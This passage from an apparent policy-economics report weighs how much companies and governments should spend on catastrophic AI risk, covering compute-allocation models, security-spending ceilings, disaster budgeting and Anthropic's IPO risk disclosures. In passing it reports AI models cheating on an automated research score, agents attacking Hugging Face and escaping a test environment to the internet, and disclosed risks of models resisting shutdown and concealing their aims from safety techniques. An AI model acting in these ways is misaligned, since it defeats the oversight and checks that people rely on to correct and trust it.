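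But customers also lose when research slows, because they get better models later and wait longer for the computing power that the developer would release once the research finished. The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of computing power, starting from the 14.8% policy. Gan measures lost services in index units, not dollars.

| Who gives up the computing power | Cut in H | Services lost | Cut in H per unit lost |
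|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the released chips at the end | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If the developer could quickly use its research chips to serve customers, the computing power for safety should come from customers' share. Otherwise, taking it from capability research does less harm. With a larger safety budget, some should come from research in either case, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

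Whether safety money should come from research or from serving customers also depends on the share of computing power that already goes to research. Above about 64%, a small cut to research barely delays progress, so the money should come from research however much computing customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that its safety money should come from slowing capability work. He acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. The comparable figure for 2025 was 62%, which favored taking the money from computing that serves customers.

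Gan's answer on who should give up computing power is therefore fragile, since it can change when a company's accounts change or when economists revise their estimates of how much customers value extra use. His results on timing are more useful to a budget-holder because, at the smaller budget, policies that take computing power only from customers come within one percentage point of the best he found.

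### How much depends on the scenario

All of these percentages come from judgements in the AI Futures Project's worked example and from Gan's own assumptions. Gan chose the 0.086 in the formula, which nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That drop was the forecasters' guess about the effect of much stricter safety rules. A different guess would have produced a different result, as Gan shows by varying the productivity of safety research.

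| Productivity of safety research (central case = 1) | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% of computing power on safety | Cut in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |

The full-speed risk also changes because the original 5% of safety research becomes more or less effective. If research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the same sacrifice by customers lowers the risk by about one percentage point instead of 17.

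Gan's central case is far more optimistic than Jones's model. Jones assumed that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level. In Gan's scenario, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% cuts H by 38%, or about 0.44% for each 1% increase in computing power for safety, which is over 40 times as effective. The two figures describe different things, since Jones considers a whole society's spending and Gan considers one company's research during the most dangerous 18 months. But no experiment supports either figure, and a gap this large matters more to a budget than many disagreements about probability.

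Gan also assumes in his model that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. For his main results, he assumes that safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, though the difficulty of labelling shared work suggests that it often does. He tests this assumption by supposing that a unit of computing power spent on safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing about that effect could face a risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary at the smallest budget he tests. Not knowing the other features he varies, such as how productive safety research is, would raise the risk by at most 0.15 points.

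### The 37% ceiling on security spending

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, for two broad kinds of computer security measure, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple case. Let E be the expected loss with no spending, and suppose that spending z reduces it to E ÷ (1 + a × z), where a is the strength of the security measures. The firm wants the lowest total of loss and spending:

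E ÷ (1 + a × z) + z.

The best z is the one at which another dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of loss:

z = [√(a × E) − 1] ÷ a.

The firm's best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is (√q − 1) ÷ q, where q = a × E. If the measures are so weak that q is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. If q is 100, it should spend 9% of the expected loss, which cuts the risk by nine-tenths. The share is highest when q is 4, at 25%. Under other formulas in Gordon and Loeb's family it can be higher, but never more than 1 ÷ e, or 36.8%.

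For the three-outcome example, with an expected cost of $1.05 billion a year, the rule gives a ceiling of $386 million, though the right amount could be far lower. For the risk that everyone in the United States dies, the trained forecasters' 2022 estimate implied an expected loss of about $166 billion a year, which would give a ceiling of roughly $61 billion. The experts' estimate implied a loss of about $1.3 trillion a year, which would give a ceiling of roughly $480 billion. The $100 billion a year that Jones mentioned in his 2025 talk falls between these two ceilings.

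The rule depends on returns diminishing smoothly. If one safeguard cost $900 million a year and removed the whole $1.05 billion expected loss, while anything cheaper achieved nothing, it would be worth buying even at 86% of that amount. Later researchers found formulas that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and still justified spending up to half of the expected loss. AI safety could have thresholds of this kind, for example if guarding against theft by a foreign intelligence service required a minimum level of security throughout a company.

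A more serious problem is that the rule counts only the firm's own loss. The developer with $100 billion to lose faced an expected cost of $150 million a year, because most of the $1 trillion loss would fall on other people. The rule would cap its spending at about $55 million, a seventh of the ceiling for society as a whole. A company could therefore follow the rule and still spend far too little. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to include harm to others, which raises the ceiling to 37% of everyone's expected loss. But a company has no financial reason to use that version unless a law or a court makes it pay for that harm.

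*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the Gordon–Loeb model to controls on what AI agents may do. The model seems to suit these controls because a company can observe many small failures by its agents and bears much of the cost itself.

### Automated safety research

If AI systems can do safety research, money spent on computing power could make up for some of the field's shortage of people. Anthropic reported an early test of this in April 2026. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's flawed answers, which resembles the problem people would face supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

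Two human researchers scored 0.23 on the task after a week. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude model, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method scored only 0.47 when the researchers applied it to coding problems, and it brought no clear improvement on one of the company's commercial models. Some of the copies also found ways to cheat on the scoring.

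The experiment is good evidence that AI can cheaply search for solutions when a computer can score the answers. It is weaker evidence about safety research in general, because many of the most important questions, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, have no automatic score. People would still have to check the results, and checking may become the bottleneck. A company that sells the model ran the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

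### How fast the field can absorb money

An estimated 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, including policy work, according to outside estimates. Assuming each person costs $500,000 for salary, equipment and support, Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year would pay for 2,000 people, nearly twice the existing field. Jones's $100 billion would pay for 200,000. Even if the field doubled every year, reaching that size would take between seven and eight years.

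Hiring too fast also raises pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of any increase in US government research spending went into higher salaries for scientists, because the number of scientists grows slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

Rapid growth in funding also caused problems in medical research. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and trained more scientists, who then applied for grants. When the growth stopped, the share of applications that succeeded fell from about a third to about a fifth. The money still paid for useful research, but a steadier increase would probably have wasted less effort.

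Money can be spent much faster on computing power than on hiring. At Anthropic's mid-2026 rate of spending, $10 billion would pay for less than six months of computing. But in Gan's formula, only half of learning responds to extra computing power, and that half has diminishing returns. A large budget would therefore have to pay for training new researchers years before it could pay for much more research, which is a reason to start early, even at a modest scale.

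### The cost of the 2026 pauses

Pausing work is another way to improve safety, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. It announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and held back the release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra.

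Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what such a pause could cost a company of that size. Anthropic spends $5.56 billion a quarter on computing, or about $430 million a week. If the 73% that does not serve paying customers stood idle for two weeks, the company would waste about $620 million. A partial pause should waste less, since the company could move chips to customers or safety research. But the estimate excludes revenue lost because new models arrive late, which may be the larger cost.

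If a life is valued at $10 million, even a $620 million pause would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone in the United States dying by 1 in 5.5 million. Whether a two-week pause achieves that depends on what the company does with the time. If the company improves its test environments, the pause removes some risk, but otherwise it mostly postpones the risk.

Share prices are a poor measure of the cost, though they imply a much larger one. The Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value on September 14 and 15, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. No slowdown had happened; the fall reflected traders' fear of lower spending on chips. Prices recovered, partly because Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI said their companies would not invest less.

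In Gan's model, a developer that slowed moderately by halving its research share would finish 4.1 months late. The delay would be 7.5 months without growth in computing power, but that growth would let the developer do the later work with many more chips.

### A flood that measured the benefit of prevention

After a flood in 1950 forced about 100,000 people out of Winnipeg, the province of Manitoba dug a 47-kilometre channel to carry the Red River around the city. It opened in 1968 and cost about C$63 million. In 1997 the river rose to a record height. Upstream in North Dakota, the water overwhelmed the dikes of Grand Forks and drove about 50,000 people from their homes, while most of Winnipeg stayed dry.

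The same flood struck a city with the channel and a city without it, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Emergency dikes also helped protect Winnipeg, so the channel doesn't explain the whole difference. The provincial government estimates that the channel has prevented more than C$40 billion of damage, but this figure is less reliable than the comparison because the city would probably have built other defences without the channel.

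Manitoba later spent about C$630 million to enlarge the channel. Engineers calculated that the original could handle all but a 1-in-90-year flood and that the larger one would handle all but a 1-in-700-year flood. The enlargement therefore cut the yearly chance of disaster by

1/90 − 1/700 ≈ 0.97 percentage points.

At an interest rate of 5%, C$630 million costs C$31.5 million a year. Dividing that annual cost by 0.97% gives C$3.3 billion, so the project was worthwhile if an overflow would do at least that much damage. Officials could easily judge whether it would, because the channel protects a city of more than 600,000 people.

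AI officials can calculate how much a programme would have to reduce risk to justify its budget. But they have no data comparable to the river records and channel measurements that flood planners use, so they can't tell whether the programme achieves that reduction.

AI companies could start measuring now how well their safety spending prevents smaller failures. Anthropic's online monitor examined more than 1 billion decisions by the company's agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. That is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, but the count doesn't show how many were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. Testers could estimate the share of harmful actions the monitor misses by planting some among the agents' work and recording how many it catches. If a $10 million improvement raised the catch rate from 90% to 95%, it would halve the number of harmful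 actions that got through, at least for actions like those planted.

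## How government budgets treat rare disasters

Manitoba's engineers could justify a larger channel because they had long records of the river. Governments struggle to budget for disasters that have no such record, both when officials judge whether a programme is worth its cost and when legislators decide whether to fund it.

### Cost-benefit rules in the United States

American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees this work and sets out the method in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. Weeks later the White House (2025) ordered OMB to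 revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, which now applies. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise restored a 1992 version of the guidance on spending programmes.

The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists a lower discount rate and more room to count effects abroad among the main changes made in 2023.

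| Issue | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 revision (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% a year | 2% a year, lower for very distant effects |
| Attitude to risk | Assume society is risk neutral, or explain why not | Analysts may count people's aversion to risk |
| Effects outside the US | Report separately | Count in the main analysis in some situations |

A benefit of $1 that arrives in 30 years is worth 13 cents today at a 7% discount rate and 55 cents at 2%. If it arrives in five years, it is worth 71 cents at 7% and 91 cents at 2%. The choice of rate therefore matters much more to someone who expects an AI catastrophe late in the century than to someone who expects one by 2031.

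Assuming risk neutrality has a larger effect for a danger that close. In the earlier example, a country with a risk aversion of 2 would pay up to $89 billion to remove a severe risk with an expected loss of $9 billion, but an analyst who followed the 2003 default would record a benefit of only $9 billion.

The rule on effects abroad also lowers the estimated benefits of prevention. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis that focuses on them leaves out most of the lives that a global catastrophe would threaten.

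Under the 2003 text, an agency must also formally estimate probabilities if a rule's yearly effects exceed $1 billion. A rule against the worst AI harms would probably need such estimates, and experts dispute those probabilities. If effects are hard to measure, the agency may use break-even analysis or describe them in words.

Agencies follow Circular A-4 when they justify regulations, and the firms that comply pay most of the cost. Congress funds research, testing and emergency stockpiles, and it can approve or refuse that money without a cost-benefit analysis.

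### The UK Green Book

Britain applies the same guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), to both policies and spending. Under it, officials should put more effort into analysing proposals that are larger, costlier, riskier or more complex. A £5 million programme against an enormous but unlikely harm could therefore get a brief analysis. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026), the guidance is mandatory for central departments, but ministers make the decisions.

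The Treasury's discount rate for short-term proposals is 3.5% a year after inflation, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. The Treasury has traditionally built this rate from three parts:

0.5% for impatience + 1% for the risk of catastrophe + 2% for rising incomes = 3.5%.

The middle part of the discount rate stands for the yearly chance that some disaster will destroy a project's benefits or change them beyond recognition. It reduces the present value of £1 received in 30 years from about 48p to 36p. That makes sense for a bridge, which is worth less if it might not survive, but much less sense for a programme meant to prevent the disaster. Under this method, a Treasury that became more worried about catastrophe would raise the discount rate, which would make long-term prevention look like worse value.

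The Treasury commissioned an independent review of the discount rate after critics complained that the Green Book dealt badly with transformational change (HM Treasury, *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, 2026). Freeman and Groom published the technical analysis in June as *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). It covers "social insurance", according to *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment from the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA. Social insurance is the extra value of projects that pay off when people are otherwise doing badly. A vaccine stockpile has this value, as would manual backups for a power grid that depends on AI. Counting it would bring British appraisal closer to giving bad outcomes the extra weight that the 2003 American default leaves out.

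### Reserves and contingent liabilities

Legislatures approve most public spending one year at a time, so a programme against an unlikely disaster has to compete every year with schools, pensions and roads. Governments keep modest reserves for surprises. The UK Treasury can advance money from a Contingencies Fund, normally up to 2% of the previous year's voted spending. In March 2020 Parliament raised the limit to 50% to deal with Covid-19.

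A government needs a reserve less than a company does because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster, unless the disaster has also ruined its credit. But borrowing afterwards can't pay for prevention that should have happened earlier.

Governments also carry contingent liabilities, which are payments they will have to make only if a particular event occurs. Some are legal promises, such as loan guarantees, and a state backstop for AI developers would be one too. Others rest only on expectations, such as the belief before 2008 that governments would rescue large banks. Economists at the International Monetary Fund studied 80 countries in 2016 and found that, on average, a country paid about 6% of its GDP for such a liability once every 12 years. That comes to about 0.5% of GDP a year, though the country pays nothing in most years.

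Ordinary accounting rules keep the least likely of these payments out of sight. Accountants usually record a liability if payment is more likely than not, mention it in a note if payment is merely possible, and leave it out if the chance is remote. A government that had promised to cover the $1 trillion loss in the three-outcome example, with its yearly chance of 0.1%, would normally record nothing, although the promise would cost $1 billion a year on average. (British departments do tell Parliament about some remote liabilities.)

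American loan guarantees are an exception. Since the early 1990s, an agency that guarantees $1 billion of loans and expects to lose 3% has had to record a cost of about $30 million when it makes the guarantee. The method works because lenders have long records of defaults. Congress did not extend it to federal flood insurance, and in 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of that programme's debt after premiums had failed to cover claims from a series of hurricanes.

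### The US Disaster Relief Fund

The main American account for disaster costs shows how a budget based on experience works. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Disaster Relief Fund, whose money does not expire at the end of the year. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) explains that FEMA leaves new disasters costing the fund more than $500 million out of its yearly request. In outline,

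request = average yearly cost of past disasters under $500 million + remaining bills from past disasters over $500 million + a reserve − money FEMA expects to recover.

FEMA normally averages past disaster costs over ten years. If it had to cover the losses in the three-outcome example, the $1 trillion loss would add nothing to its budget request, both because such a loss has never happened and because it is over the limit. If the fund paid more than half of the $1 billion loss, that loss would add nothing either, and the request would include none of the $1.05 billion expected cost. After a catastrophe, the formula would include the unpaid bills but still leave out the chance of a second catastrophe.

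Congress used a similar method when it capped federal spending in 2011. It let some disaster money exceed the caps, up to a limit based on the average for the previous ten years, excluding the highest and lowest. If one year in a decade had $1 trillion in losses and the other nine had none, that average would be zero.

Congress usually pays for large disasters through supplemental appropriations, extra money that it approves after the event. Most of the money in FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund has come this way. From 2013 to 2019, FEMA committed an average of $12.6 billion a year to major disasters. In 2020 it committed six times as much, mostly because of Covid-19.

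| Fiscal year | Committed to major disasters | Left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $10.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2018 | $25.9 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 2020 | $76.6 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | $37.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | $38.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $51.9 billion | $8.4 billion |

The system has delivered the money, sometimes quickly. The major-disaster account fell from $22.25 billion on October 1, 2024, to $3.61 billion about two months later, partly because of Hurricanes Helene and Milton. President Biden asked for another $40 billion, and Congress approved $29 billion.

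A large disaster can slow preparations for the next one. While FEMA waits for more funding, it protects urgent relief by postponing all other work, including projects that would reduce future damage. It delayed about $8 billion of long-term recovery and prevention work in 2023 and $9.5 billion in 2024.

In 2018 Congress tried to protect prevention by setting aside part of the fund for grants to reduce future losses. The share depended on spending on recent disasters, so it also gave no weight to an unprecedented event. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the grant programme. Two months later, President Trump requested a record $26.5 billion for the fund (Frank, *Trump seeks record-high FEMA funding after vowing to cut agency*, 2025). In its 2027 budget, the White House proposes cutting FEMA's other grants by $1.3 billion, arguing that many are wasteful.

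Some AI disasters might not qualify for the main account. The law defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A virus engineered with AI's help might qualify, since the president declared Covid-19 a major disaster in every state. A cyberattack that froze hospital computers or bank payments would more likely count as an "emergency", which FEMA pays for from a much smaller account that received $558 million in 2019.

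### AI in the UK National Risk Register

Some governments list possible disasters and score them. The UK government published its latest list, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on July 14, 2026. It is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 95 risks.

Officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They then score the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), using the most severe consequences across areas such as human welfare, the economy and security. They also estimate the chance of it happening within two years for malicious acts and within five years for everything else.

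| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Suppose the $1 trillion loss in the example has a 0.1% chance each year, whether it comes from an accident or an attack. As an accident, it would have a 0.5% chance over five years (1 − 0.999⁵) and would score 2 for likelihood. As an attack, it would have a 0.1999% chance over two years, just low enough to score 1.

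The scores also stop distinguishing between risks at the extremes. A disaster that killed a few thousand people and one that killed millions could both score 5 for impact, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores the same as 1 in a billion. This matters little when officials plan for ambulances and backup generators, which many disasters require, but it makes the scores a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because two risks with the same scores could differ a thousandfold in expected cost.

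The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks by a separate method, so AI has no score of its own. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of these risks, including climate change. The officials responsible for each sudden risk must also show how AI affects it, for example by automating cyberattacks. The 2026 register has new entries for attacks on water systems and for the failure of widely used digital systems. The second, based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024, is similar to a correlated failure of AI systems.

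A category for gradual risks suits job losses or disinformation better than AI agents breaking out of a test. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department keeps an AI risk register that includes such loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). But the public has no likelihood or impact score for comparing AI with a pandemic.

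A high risk score may still lead to little spending. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, wrote in 2021 that a pandemic had been at the top of government risk registers for a decade but had received far too little attention from economists, including its own staff. The government spent more than £400 million on the antiviral drug Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013, but it began buying before it published its first register in 2008. Officials had imagined an influenza pandemic, and Tamiflu, which treats influenza, does nothing against Covid-19. In 2024, the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case.

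### The American assessment of catastrophic risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Its definition of existential risk, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, covers only human extinction.

The department turned to RAND, which published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives likelihoods only where RAND thought this feasible. Its AI chapter discusses how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the collapse of essential systems, and the possibility that people lose control of their future. RAND concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been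 increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

The American assessment gives AI its own chapter, whereas the British register spreads it across other risks. Neither document gives a probability that a budget official could multiply by a loss, and neither government has a published rule for setting spending based on an assessment. The 2022 Act calls for plans and an exercise as well as the assessment, but creates no fund for prevention.

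Asteroid defence shows how a rare danger can get a budget line. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across. Yearly funding rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. One agency had the job, and anyone could check its progress by counting the asteroids it had found. An AI safety agency could have a similar target, such as testing every model above a certain capability before release, though tests establish a model's safety less clearly than detection establishes an asteroid's location.

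### Whether voters reward preparation

Politicians may underspend on prevention because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each county, they estimated

vote share of the president's party = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparation + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect.

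Damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore come from comparing changes in spending within a county with changes elsewhere.

Relief won votes. The estimate of β₂ was 0.454, so increasing relief from $1 to $10 a person added

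0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77 percentage points

to the share of the president's party, or about one vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparation had no significant effect. In keeping with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004 and only $195 million on preparation.

Yet preparation seemed to be excellent value. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparation spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four years by 0.105%, about $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one election cycle, or about $15 counting later years. The statistical margin of error on the $7.37 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13. These are average returns, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project would probably return somewhat less.

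Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as payments for lost crops, and not when it took the form of public services, such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments rather than relief in general. That is discouraging for AI safety, which makes no such payments and whose best result is preventing a disaster, which voters would not see.

Later surveys suggest more public support for preparation. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster relief and preparation. The typical respondent gave 48% to preparation, which received only about 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010. Respondents who read that preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more. Patient people also gave more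 to preparation, but personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference. If the same holds for AI, explaining what prevention achieves might increase public support more than experiencing an incident would.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports that people still supported prevention when it meant higher taxes or less relief. One of the researchers says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that voter backlash is unlikely if the spending is bipartisan and not wasteful and officials explain why it is needed.

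Voting records still support the older finding that voters do not reward prevention. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) found that prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on public finances but did not win incumbents any votes at the next election. People can favour prevention in a survey and still not think of it when they vote. If the surveys are right, politicians can fund AI safety without much fear of losing votes, but they should not expect to gain any.

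### Proposed reforms

One reform is to include the expected cost of catastrophes in the budget every year, as American agencies do with loan guarantees. President Obama's first budget, in 2009, included an allowance for the probable cost of future disasters. If a budget recorded $1 billion a year for the $1 trillion loss in the example, a $300 million programme that halved the chance of that loss would appear as a net saving of $200 million, instead of as $300 million of extra spending.

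As with a fee for a state backstop, it is hard to decide which probability to use. An agency that wanted a larger budget would have reason to exaggerate both the risk and its success in reducing it. An independent body could set the figures, but it would have no better evidence about AI than anyone else. The budget entry would be more credible for pandemics or AI-assisted fraud, where there are losses to count.

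Independent reports on fiscal risks do not have to reduce a risk to a single number. The Office for Budget Responsibility has published such reports since 2017, and the Treasury has to respond to them. A report on AI could estimate what the government would owe in several scenarios, such as a week without electronic payments, without claiming to know the probability of each. But the Office's staff can also overlook a danger, as its admission about the pandemic shows, and publishing a report does not set aside any money.

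Multi-year funds would help most with training researchers years before a government needs them. In 2004 the United States committed $5.6 billion over ten years to Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies need years to develop such products and have almost no other customers, so a promise of future purchases mattered more than a grant. But committing money in advance can tie a government to a bad choice. In 2006 the government cancelled the project's first large contract, worth $877 million, after the supplier failed to deliver an anthrax vaccine. The fund was also partly a response to a past attack, the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

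A fund that sits unused is also easy to cut. Mexico ran a disaster fund for more than two decades, with a legal minimum for its yearly contribution and a smaller fund for prevention. In 2020, when the government was short of money during the pandemic, Congress voted to abolish the trust that held the disaster money, along with more than 100 others, three years before Hurricane Otis destroyed much of Acapulco.

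## What companies report about catastrophic AI risk

Officials who want to weigh AI safety against other spending depend on developers for much of their information, because developers know the most about their own systems. A developer can disclose a rare, severe risk in its accounts, its investor filings, or the safety reports it publishes about its models, and different rules govern each.

### Company accounts

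The rules that keep unlikely payments out of government accounts apply to companies too. A company records a probable loss, describes a possible one in a note to its accounts and usually leaves out a remote one. International rules treat a loss as probable if it is "more likely than not", but American accountants often take the word to mean a likelihood of 70% or more.

Suppose a company faces two lawsuits over things it has already done, and also carries the $1 trillion risk from the three-outcome example.

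| | Probability | Payment | Expected cost | Treatment under international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller lawsuit | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | Company records $100 million |
| Larger lawsuit | 40% | $1 billion | $400 million | Company describes it in a note |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% a year | $1 trillion | $1 billion a year | None |

The accounts would omit the item with the highest expected cost. Even a 60% chance of a disaster next year would not count as a liability this year, because both sets of accounting rules cover only obligations that arise from past events.

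American standard-setters adopted their rule in 1975, partly because companies had been setting aside vague reserves in good years and drawing on them in bad ones to make profits look steady. The rule also stops insurers from recording the cost of a hurricane before it happens. An AI developer could still save $1.05 billion a year against a catastrophe, but it could not record the money as a cost, so it would report the same profit as an otherwise identical rival that saved nothing.

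Recording the risk could noticeably change a large developer's reported results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic carried the risk in the example and had to record the risk's expected cost, the loss would have been about $830 million. The company does report $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, because it has already signed the contracts.

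A lawsuit can bring part of the risk into a company's accounts. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Accountants have to assess that case like any other, but they would judge how likely the company is to lose in court, which may have little to do with how likely a catastrophe is.

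### Anthropic's prospectus

US securities law takes more account of unlikely events than accounting rules do. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size, which is close to an expected-cost test. A remote catastrophe can therefore belong in a prospectus even though it does not belong in the accounts, but the company does not have to state its probability or size.

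Anthropic states on the prospectus cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore justify some safety spending that lowers profits. The cover also carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

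The risk section of Anthropic's filing fills 93 of 335 pages (28%), according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) to risks in its filing.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how seriously it takes catastrophe. Most of the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing concern ordinary hazards, such as losing staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers. Long lists are also normal, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

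Some of Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusual. It says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It warns that models may resist being shut down, and that a model helping to build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. It also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. This matters for budgeting because the company's own estimates of the risk may become less reliable as its models become more capable.

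Readers disagree about whether this disclosure is candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger a lot and mentions existential risk only briefly, while trying to sound like a normal company. The passages that reporters quote partly support him, because Anthropic usually describes the consequence of a safety failure as harm to its business, through its reputation, new regulation or legal claims. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, who can lose at most the value of their shares, so it covers harm to everyone else only where that harm also affects the company.

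Press accounts that quote the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing at length give no probability of a catastrophe, estimate of the loss or total for safety spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) does report a $200 million commitment to studying AI's economic disruption. People at the company have, however, given probabilities in public. Fortune's article puts chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Evan Hubinger's figure was above 10% within a decade.

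Rijo quotes a passage, added in an amendment on November 2, saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the expected rate of progress. In August, the company had said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders can check a statement like the November one within months if the company publishes its measurements.

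OpenAI's filing is not public. American companies may submit a draft to the regulator confidentially and publish it only shortly before they begin marketing the shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the listing because of mounting safety risks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) later reported that OpenAI might list as early as 2027.

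### Whether investors priced the warning

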